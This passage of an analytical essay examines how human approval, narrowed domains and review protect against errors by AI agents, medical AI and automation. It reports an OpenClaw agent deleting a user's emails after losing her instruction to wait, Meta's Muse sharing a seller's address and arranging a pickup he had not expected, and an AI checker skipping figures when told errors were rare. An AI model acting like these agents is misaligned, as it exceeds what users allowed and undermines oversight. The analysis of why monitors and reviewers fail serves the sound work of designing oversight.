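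According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believes the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the shortening of long conversations that Anthropic also warns Claude Code users about. If she is right, the shortened conversation probably left out her instruction to wait.

The approval step existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced it. In Claude Code, by contrast, the software around the model enforces the approval prompts. An email connection that let the agent read and sort messages but not delete them could have given Yue similar protection. The agent might still have lost her instruction and tried to delete messages, but the attempt would have failed.

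Weeks of testing gave her little warning. If compaction was the cause, inbox size was one limit of the agent's operating domain, and the test inbox was too small to reach it. Her supervision didn't help either, although she noticed the problem as it happened.

No attacker was involved, and Meta says the Rule of Two isn't enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes. But the rule requires a reliable check on an agent with all three properties, and a developer who took that requirement seriously would not have relied on a sentence in a chat.

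### A simulated day with 113 users

When software does enforce approval, the result depends on what people approve. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated assistant as it sorted out their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans.

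The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, but under one of three arrangements:

- **Approving everything (34 people).** The user allowed or denied every action.
- **Automated screening (44 people).** A language model had judged each action in advance. It let eight of the required actions run and sent the other ten actions to the user, including all seven cases of overreach.
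- **Standing rules (35 people).** Before the day began, the user chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approving everything | Automated screening | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
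| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Users completed nearly all the required actions under every arrangement. After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving everything, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated screening, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Setting rules saved some time, but the saving was too small and variable to be statistically reliable.

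The screening model didn't block anything. It sent every case of overreach to the user, so a person had approved each one that went ahead. Users in this group answered 10 requests instead of 18, but there is no sign that this made them stricter. Even 18 requests may be too few to cause much fatigue.

### Why users' own rules protected so little

The 35 people with standing rules set 140 rules, choosing "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They faced 245 overreaching actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, but also blocked 11 actions that the users' goals required. "Allow" rules let 15 overreaching actions through. "Ask" rules returned the other 199 to the users, who approved 133 of them.

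So when users could restrict the assistant in advance, they mostly chose to review its actions instead, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they reviewed. They approved each of the seven actions more often than users in the other groups did:

| Overreaching action | Approving everything | Automated screening | Standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
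| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Counting the call to the airport makes people look more careless than they were, since many users would welcome it. Without it, the approval rates fall to 32, 40 and 61 percent, but their order stays the same.

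The last column could also exaggerate the gap because it excludes anyone whose rule was "never". The people most worried about their private messages would have blocked access in advance, leaving more relaxed users to answer the request. Even counting all 35 people, including the ten with a "never" rule for private information and the two with an "allow" rule, 54 percent let the assistant read their private messages, more than in either of the other groups.

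Yan's experiment can't show why. People who had set rules may have felt that the rules were already protecting them. Users reported feeling highly in control under all three arrangements, regardless of how much overreach they blocked. Their earlier opinions didn't reliably predict what they would block either. Before the simulation, users answered questions about similar actions. "Ask" rules later referred 56 overreaching actions to users who had said the assistant should never take them, and the users approved 24.

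The categories partly explain why people chose "ask" over "never". A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. But every attempt to access private information was overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked nothing users wanted, and 23 of the 35 still chose "ask". That was reasonable, because they couldn't know what the assistant would try to do.

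Yan suggests narrower rules. For example, after the user has approved several messages to the same person, the assistant could offer to stop asking about that recipient while still asking about new ones. Yan would have the user confirm the new rule, which gives some protection against the problem Salerno and colleagues warn about, where users approve requests because they are tired of being asked. For actions the user can reverse, the assistant could instead show a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels.

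### How far the experiment can be trusted

Assignment to the groups was only partly random, because Yan added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment left it with too few. The original random sample had only 16 people with standing rules, but they also blocked 25 points less overreach than people who approved everything, so the later additions didn't create the difference.

The setting is a bigger concern. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and nobody's own money or messages were at risk. People might be more careful with their real bank accounts, or less careful after months of harmless requests. The assistant also overreached very often, in seven of 18 actions. Anthropic's paid testers, who rarely saw dangerous commands, refused only 13.6 percent of them. The 59.6 percent that Yan found is therefore probably too high for an assistant that rarely oversteps, though the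 two studies also used very different tasks and people.

The experiment also didn't test limits set by developers. Denying the assistant access to private messages, or letting it spend money only on what the user had requested, might have blocked much more overreach than any of the three groups did. And only 16 of the 140 standing rules, the "never" rules, restricted the assistant at all. The poor result for standing rules is therefore weak evidence against restriction.

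The perfect record of the "never" rules also depended on Yan having already put each action in the simulation in the right category. A real assistant would have to do this itself. Yan built a program that sorts agents' tools into categories from their descriptions, and tested it on 120 tools that people had labelled. When a rule forbade a category, the program let through 14 percent of the tools in it and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share let through to 11 percent, but raised needless interruptions to 7 percent.

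### Limits and confirmations in the agents of late 2026

Companies that sell personal assistants still require human confirmation for payments. Meta launched its assistant, Muse, in September 2026. Each user's agent runs in its own virtual machine, a software-made computer separate from other users' (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). Connecting a shop, letting Muse read an inbox and authorising a purchase require three separate permissions, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Muse can compare products after the user closes the app, but it needs separate approval for every purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method.

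OpenAI's assistants, called dots, also combine the two strategies. Each dot has its own computer and works through the apps its user connects, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The user chooses what the dot can do alone and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts.

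In November, OpenAI added a digital wallet for shopping, at first for Pro subscribers in the United States. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the wallet replaces the card details with a payment token. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. A language model can't supply a fingerprint, so this step, unlike Yue's, doesn't depend on the model retaining an instruction. The scan shows that the user was there, but they could still approve the purchase without reading the list of items.

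Messages are harder to divide up than payments, because an ordinary reply can commit the user to something. In late September, Matt Robb of Toronto was using Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising anyone was coming. Robb was out, and the buyer left without the keyboard after about 20 minutes.

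According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), a standing permission to send Marketplace messages had allowed Muse to arrange the pickup. Robb had expected Muse to ask again before a visit. Meta was investigating, and Sood thought it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Either way, the same permission covered answering a question about a keyboard and giving a stranger a home address. Muse was also reading a stranger's messages, using private information and replying. Meta's rule allows that combination only with approval or another reliable check.

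Email raises the same problem. *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) advises users not to let Anthropic's assistant send messages without their approval. A narrower permission might let an assistant answer routine questions but hold any message that contains an address, an appointment or a price. The software would have to recognise those messages reliably, which is harder than recognising a payment.

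OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchases over time. If it removes the confirmation step for some purchases, a spending cap and a list of approved shops could replace it. The payment system could enforce both without interpreting the user's request, but the assistant could still buy the wrong item from an approved shop at a price within the cap.

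## Eye screening and prescriptions: a narrow task with review withdrawn in stages

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a test for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can cause blindness. Staff at a doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and software gives the result. According to The Hospitalist, it was the first device the FDA allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

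### One camera and one question

The FDA's decision, republished by Innolitics, permits the test only for adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. The office must use the Topcon NW400 camera. The software determines only whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, and those who test negative return for another test in 12 months.

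The software gives a result only if the photographs are good enough, as Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* explains. METEO similarly rejected sentences it couldn't fully analyse. Staff can retake a blurred photograph or send the patient for an ordinary eye examination, but a wrong result could delay treatment by a year.

Abràmoff and colleagues, in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Trained operators ran the test. Certified photographers also took wider, stereoscopic photographs and retinal scans of the same patients, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded those. The experts could therefore find disease that the software's own photographs didn't show. The trial had three main results:

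- The software identified 87.2 percent of the people who had more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity). The target was 85 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2.
- It cleared 90.7 percent of the people who didn't have it (its specificity), against a target of 82.5 percent.
- It could judge the images of 96.1 percent of participants.

In the trial, 23.8 percent of participants had the disease. Among 1,000 similar patients with usable images, the software would correctly refer about 208, miss about 30, and refer about 71 unnecessarily. An eye specialist examines everyone referred and can correct those 71 mistakes. But nobody would check the about 720 patients with negative results again until their next test, including the 30 whose disease was missed.

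Whether 30 missed cases is acceptable depends on what would happen without the test. An FDA official quoted by Retinal Physician said that about half of people with diabetes don't see their eye doctor every year. An eye doctor who made no mistakes but saw only half of these 1,000 patients would miss about 119 of the 238 with the disease. The comparison assumes that the test reaches the people who skip yearly visits and that they are no sicker than the rest.

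### New cameras and wider use

IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore. According to Innolitics, an updated version that the FDA cleared in 2021 covered the same patients and used the same camera. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, has since paired a newer version with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one photograph of each eye instead of two and captures less of the retina. The new camera changes the images the software receives, so the results of the 2018 trial don't automatically apply. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the company funded a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023, and the FDA advised on what to measure.

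The recent review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports the manufacturer's count of more than 1,000 clinics using the test, a figure that measures adoption rather than accuracy. The review also notes that the manufacturer, not the clinician, accepts contractual liability for the result, and calls this arrangement exceptional.

There is some evidence that such tests reach more patients. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial in which an autonomous test raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 percent. It also notes that developers lose a continual source of feedback when the clinician is removed. Developers of rival tests have kept the question just as narrow. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, tested one on more than 1,200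 patients, again looking for more than mild retinopathy in people without a previous diagnosis.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

IDx-DR had to pass a trial before clinics could rely on it. Utah is instead collecting evidence while companies treat real patients, with physicians checking every decision at first and fewer later. Waymo widened its driving domain in stages, but Utah plans to keep the task narrow and withdraw physician review.

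The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for common medicines. OAIP's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the process:

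1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
3. The AI asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
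4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It sends complicated or contradictory cases to a physician.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a physician.

Nolla Health's pilot, which Utah announced in October 2026, goes further because its AI diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions. OAIP's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the medicines and exclusions, and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the stages of review.

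| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription | Diagnose acne and prescribe a treatment |
| Medicines | About 190 | A short list of skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid |
| Main exclusions | Controlled substances, injections and any change of dose | Medicines taken by mouth, severe acne, patients under 18, and pregnant or breastfeeding patients |
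| First stage | A physician approves every renewal, originally for 250 patients | A physician approves every prescription for 100 patients |
| Second stage | Physicians review every decision afterwards, originally for the next 1,000 patients | A physician reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient |
| Third stage | Physicians review 5 to 10 percent each month | A physician checks a weekly sample |

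OAIP describes the stages for pilots like Nolla's somewhat differently. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move on only after "hundreds of cases" in which physicians agreed with the AI at least 95 percent of the time and the AI missed no hard stops, which are conditions, such as pregnancy, that must block a prescription. Weekly reviews follow, then a monthly sample of at least 10 percent. In all the pilots, each prescription carries a physician's name and licence, even when no physician reads it before the patient gets the medicine.

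### What 100 error-free cases prove

Suppose the AI makes an error in a fraction *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Cases without an error | 95 percent upper bound on the error rate |
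|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

So if Nolla's first 100 prescriptions are all correct, its AI may still be wrong up to about three times in 100. The true rate could be far lower, but 100 cases are too few to show that. A single error among the 100 would raise the upper bound to about 4.7 percent. OAIP requires only 95 percent agreement, which allows 25 disagreements in 500 cases.

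The bound applies only to patients like those already treated. Suppose 2 percent of future patients have a condition that the AI always mishandles. There is a 13 percent chance that the first 100 patients include nobody with that condition. The AI's overall error rate would be 2 percent, within the bound, but every patient with the condition would get the wrong prescription.

This was a serious problem with Doctronic's original plan, which would have moved to the second stage after 250 patients, an average of fewer than two for each of about 190 medicines. OAIP has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is a substantial improvement, although a good record with the most common medicine in a group could still hide errors with a rare one.

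The requirement that the AI miss no hard stops has a similar weakness. If only 20 of 500 patients should have triggered one, the relevant sample is 20. Catching all 20 leaves an upper bound of about 14 percent on the AI's miss rate.

Changing the software also weakens the evidence from physician review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians had found it too cautious. Physicians would not have checked the new version, and the additional patients it approved would likely be the less clear-cut cases.

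Finally, the calculation counts only errors that the reviewer notices. If physicians notice half of the AI's errors, 100 cases without a noticed error are compatible with a true error rate of about 6 percent, and 500 such cases with a rate of about 1.2 percent.

### Results from Doctronic's first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results OAIP published in May 2026 from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 percent. They thought 31 percent of the cases the AI sent them didn't need their attention. OAIP wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

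For every 1,000 requests, then, the AI recommended about 720 renewals, and physicians hesitated over about 65 of them. Some of these may not have been AI errors, because a careful physician may ask for a test result that turns out to be normal. OAIP's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, rates the disagreements reported up to then as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found potential vulnerabilities, but OAIP thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

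Fierce Healthcare reports a more favourable figure, that at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. But the second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it, even though a second physician might have questioned some renewals the first approved. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. OAIP has started an independent review.

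The physicians also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. OAIP's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a pharmacy dispensing record may leave out, including recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, new kidney disease and a hospital's decision to stop a medicine. A patient may not know or mention these things. The AI and the physician could then agree on a wrong renewal, which would raise the agreement rate. In the IDx-DR trial, the graders had better images than the software. A comparable test in Utah would give some reviewers the patient's full medical record and count how often they reached a different decision.

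### Physicians' objections and the replies

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a physician may need to adjust the dose or notice a side effect. It also argued that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without being assessed can stay on outdated treatment for years.

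The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that practising clinicians had reviewed the plan, that the AI couldn't start or change a treatment, and that a physician still approved every renewal. The physician's approval is a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't justify the later ones. OAIP has since set up a working group with the board, which now reviews new proposals.

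In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) focused on the later stages. It argued that the AI's agreement with physicians doesn't by itself show that it is safe to use alone, and that physicians may trust its recommendations too readily. It asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed them to be safe. It also wanted evaluators to measure whether the AI misses important problems and whether it treats some groups of patients worse than others.

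OAIP's best reply is that clinicians often review ordinary renewals less carefully than the objections imply. Its memorandum describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. It also notes that Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill from their own records. Refusing a renewal can also do harm, because the patient may go without medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. But OAIP's early status report had no strong evidence that the pilot improved access or health, and most of those measurements were due in later stages.

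OAIP concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. But it recommended against requiring access to health records, partly because about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and patients could refuse both. OAIP argued that the list of medicines already excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, the list includes the diabetes medicine metformin, for which OAIP considers kidney tests relevant in the same memorandum.

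OAIP did narrow the domain in response to some of the objections. It removed the heart-rhythm medicine flecainide and the headache medicine butalbital. It also proposed asking about bleeding before each renewal of three blood-thinning medicines, and requiring a recent blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, was also concerned that the contract left Doctronic's responsibility for injuries unclear, and that companies might make large changes to an accepted system without facing the original level of scrutiny. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. To address the first concern, OAIP proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. For Nolla, OAIP's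 *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids such disclaimers from the start. The second concern remains, since Pavelle hopes to add medicines, possibly including injections, once the system has proved safe.

### When only a sample is left

Doctronic was still in the first stage seven months after its launch. Its agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless OAIP extended it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, so the decision to reduce review rests mainly with the state. OAIP has given no results for Nolla in its answers to the public.

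In the final stage of Doctronic's plan, physicians would review only 5 to 10 percent of renewals, after the pharmacy had received them. A review that small can't protect most patients, but it can reveal a recurring fault. Suppose a software update causes ten errors in a month with 1,000 renewals. Physicians who check a random 10 percent and recognise every error they see have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If they check 5 percent, the chance is about 40 percent.

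For pilots like Nolla's, OAIP can also reinstate physician review. Companies must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and a physician must then go back to approving every prescription. This safeguard suits acne creams better than medicines for chronic illness. A patient whose skin reacts badly to a cream will probably notice within days and know the cause, but a patient whose kidneys slowly deteriorate on a renewed medicine may not notice for months and may never connect the damage with the renewal.

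## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In nearly every case, the people deploying a system relied on a measurable sign that its output was safe or that a reviewer was paying attention. METEO's designers relied on a complete parse, Ford on road maps and the direction of the driver's gaze, and Utah on physicians' agreement with the AI. Many of the failures happened when the sign was present but the output was unsafe or the reviewer wasn't paying attention.

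| Case | Domain, and what enforces it | When a person acts | Fallback | Assumption that failed or is untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEO | Routine forecasts; message codes and a complete parse | When the program rejects a sentence, and in later years after translation too | A translator | A complete parse means a good translation |
| TAUM-AVIATION | Hydraulics manuals; a complete parse | After translation | A specialist translator | Few sentences will need the fallback |
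| Caterpillar | Approved words and grammar; a checker in the text editor | While writing | The writer rephrases | A sentence that passes means what the writer intended |
| US hospitals | No limit on the tool; staff decide which texts are critical | After translation | A qualified translator | Untested: staff recognise critical texts, and translators catch the errors |
| Tesla Autopilot | Road types in a manual; mostly the driver | Continuously | The driver | Drivers follow the manual and stay attentive |
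| Ford BlueCruise | Mapped highways; software | Continuously | The driver, then automatic slowing | Eyes pointed at the windscreen are watching the road |
| Waymo | Approved areas, roads and weather; maps and software | When the car asks for help | The car stops | The car recognises the edge of its domain and can stop there safely |
| Claude Code | Folders and internet domains; a sandbox | Before an action, unless a second model decides | The agent finds another way or asks | People read what they approve |
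| OpenClaw inbox | A sentence in the chat; the model itself | Before each deletion | The user stops the agent by hand | The model retains the instruction |
| IDx-DR | One camera and one question; clinic staff and an image-quality check | After a positive result | New photographs or an ordinary eye examination | None reported, though the test missed about one case in eight in its trial |
| Utah's pilots | Listed medicines and exclusions; software | Before each prescription at first, afterwards later on | A physician | Untested: physicians' agreement shows that a prescription is safe |

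The cases differ most in what happens if nobody acts. A rejected sentence waits for a translator, but a car keeps moving, and stopping it on a freeway creates a new hazard. The reviewers also differ in how much they can know without relying on the AI, since a translator has the original text and a physician in Utah has mostly what the AI collected.

### A worked example

Suppose an organisation has 100,000 cases to process. Of these, 80 percent fall inside the system's domain, where it gets 0.1 percent wrong, and 20 percent fall outside, where it gets 5 percent wrong. People who handle the outside cases themselves get 1 percent wrong. All of these numbers are invented. They give three quantities:

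- *I*, the system's errors inside the domain: 80,000 × 0.001 = 80
- *O*, its errors outside the domain if it handles everything: 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000
- *H*, the errors people would make on all the outside cases: 20,000 × 0.01 = 200

Let *c* be the catch rate, initially 70 percent, and *ℓ* the leak rate, 5 percent.

| Strategy | Errors left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | *I* + *O* | 1,080 |
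| Review everything | (1 − *c*)(*I* + *O*) | 324 |
| Narrow the domain, ignoring the excluded cases | *I* + *ℓO* | 130 |
| Narrow the domain, with people handling the excluded cases | *I* + *ℓO* + (1 − *ℓ*)*H* | 320 |
| Do both, with a 70 percent catch rate | (1 − *c*)(*I* + *ℓO*) + (1 − *ℓ*)*H* | 229 |
| Do both, with a 30 percent catch rate | The same formula | 281 |

A company that counted only its system's mistakes would report 130 errors. But people would make another 190 on the 19,000 cases the system passed to them, so restricting scope is hardly better than requiring human review. In *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) asks researchers to do similar accounting by comparing whole workflows and following each one until someone uses the result.

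The last two rows differ because narrowing makes errors rarer. When reviewers see everything, about one case in 93 contains an error. After narrowing, they see 81,000 cases with 130 errors, or about one error in 623 cases. If seeing fewer errors makes reviewers less watchful and their catch rate drops to 30 percent, review removes 39 errors instead of 91.

If checking a case takes two minutes, reviewing 81,000 cases takes 2,700 hours, or about 69 hours for each of the 39 errors caught. With a 70 percent catch rate, it would take about 30 hours per error. Lijo uses a similar ratio, the break-even defect cost, to judge whether an AI tool saves time overall. Here, adding review is worthwhile only if a missed error would take more than 69 hours to fix or would do irreparable harm.

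### Which inputs reverse the ranking

Review alone and narrowing alone perform so similarly here that almost any change reverses their ranking. Review does better if the catch rate is above 70.4 percent, the leak rate is above 5.5 percent, or the error rate of the people handling excluded cases is above 1.02 percent. An organisation could not know these figures so precisely in advance, so it should treat the two as equal in this case.

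Larger changes can also make review alone better than combining it with a narrowed domain. The table assumes that review catches 30 percent of the errors that remain after the domain is narrowed.

| Change to the example | Review alone | Narrowing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 324 | 320 | 281 |
| Review alone catches 90% | 108 | 320 | 281 |
| Review alone catches 50% | 540 | 320 | 281 |
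| The leak rate is 20% | 324 | 440 | 356 |
| People get 2% of excluded cases wrong | 324 | 510 | 471 |
| The system gets 10% of outside cases wrong | 624 | 370 | 316 |
| Only 5% of cases are outside the domain | 104 | 155 | 123 |

The test is simpler if the catch rate is the same with and without narrowing. Narrowing then improves on review only if people make fewer errors on the excluded cases than the system and its reviewer would together. In the original example, people get 1 percent of these cases wrong. The system gets 5 percent wrong and the reviewer misses 30 percent of those errors, so 1.5 percent of the cases are still wrong after review. A catch rate above 80 percent would bring this below 1 percent, and the organisation would then make fewer errors by letting the system handle every case under review.

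The formulas also leave out correct answers that reviewers wrongly change. After narrowing, the system gets about 80,870 cases right. If reviewers wrongly changed one in 2,000 of these, they would introduce about 40 errors, which would cancel out the 39 they catch. The same rate would matter much less with review alone, where reviewers catch 756 errors.

### Do people catch a smaller share when errors are rare?

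The classic experiment on complacency only partly supports the assumed fall from 70 to 30 percent. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

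After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing what it had missed. Predictable automation made them less watchful, but this comparison doesn't show that more reliable routines are harder to monitor. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. Reviewers might therefore catch more failures if they had nothing else to do, although few drivers or developers work that way.

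Studies of visual search test rarity more directly. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. In the worked example, narrowing cuts the error rate over almost the same range, from 1.08 to 0.16 percent, but the catch rate is assumed to fall less than it did in the game. The comparison is loose because the game's figures are for individual kinds of item, while the example combines every kind of error.

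*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches where about half the images contained a target and searches where 1 to 30 percent did. In individual studies, making targets rarer raised the share of targets people missed from about 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent.

The meta-analysis provides clear evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare because they demand more evidence before reporting one, not because they become worse at telling targets from other objects. Their threshold for reporting a target rose by about 1.8 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their ability to distinguish targets showed no reliable change. Professionals, including radiologists and airport screeners, shifted about as much as novices. This suggests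 that teaching reviewers what errors look like won't solve the problem, because they can recognise an error and still be too reluctant to report it.

The effect may be smaller in the workplace. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and most reviewers don't get that feedback. But a developer who has approved 500 commands without trouble has in effect received 500 signals that there was nothing to find.

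If expectations cause the misses, planting known errors should help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this by adding known targets and telling people afterwards whether they had found them. People then missed fewer rare targets, but the improvement was mainly for the kinds that had been planted. A hospital that planted only wrong doses in its translations might not make its translators better at noticing a missing "not".

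A reviewer could also catch a smaller share of rare errors without being careless. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time needed to find one. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*. Finding it saves *S* minutes, the cost of a missed error minus the cost of repairing it now. Another minute of checking is worthwhile until

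*q* × *S* × (1/*κ*) × e^(−*V*/*κ*) = 1.

At that point the reviewer's chance of missing an error is *κ*/(*qS*), so the catch rate is 1 − *κ*/(*qS*). As *q* falls, so does the best catch rate, until checking isn't worth doing. In Lijo's illustration, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with later, so *S* is 590. The best catch rate is then 83 percent if 5 percent of drafts contain errors, 22 percent if 1.08 percent do, and zero if 0.16 percent do.

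Telling reviewers to try harder may achieve little if the work isn't worth their time. Making errors easier to find helps more. If the average search took one minute instead of five, the best catch rate at an error rate of 1.08 percent would rise from 22 to 84 percent. In the model, reviewers know the error rate and weigh every consequence, including those for other people, but many real reviewers don't.

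### Recent tests with AI

Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers. One language model wrote short briefs from company filings, and another checked the nine figures in each. When Lijo told the checker that the writer made errors a tenth as often as it did, the checker examined seven fewer figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. It also tended to check either everything or almost nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual decline in checking. An organisation that replaces tired human reviewers with a second AI may therefore still have a reviewer that checks less because it expects few errors.

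Tests of human reviewers show low catch rates, but most don't vary how often the AI is wrong. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the draft stated something false or left something out. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early, which is better evidence that reviewers tire than that they miss more when errors are rare.

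In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds with help from an AI. The participants learned that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. In the experiment, the researchers set its accuracy at 90 percent for the first ten recordings, then lowered it to 60, 50 and finally zero percent.

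Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 to 58 percent. Afterwards, only 12.5 percent reported that the AI had got worse, though 37.5 percent did when the researchers asked directly about changes. The AI alone would have done better than the physicians on the first ten recordings, so reviewers can overrule correct answers as well as miss wrong ones. The last ten recordings had mismatched sound and pictures, which makes the final accuracy figure harder to interpret.

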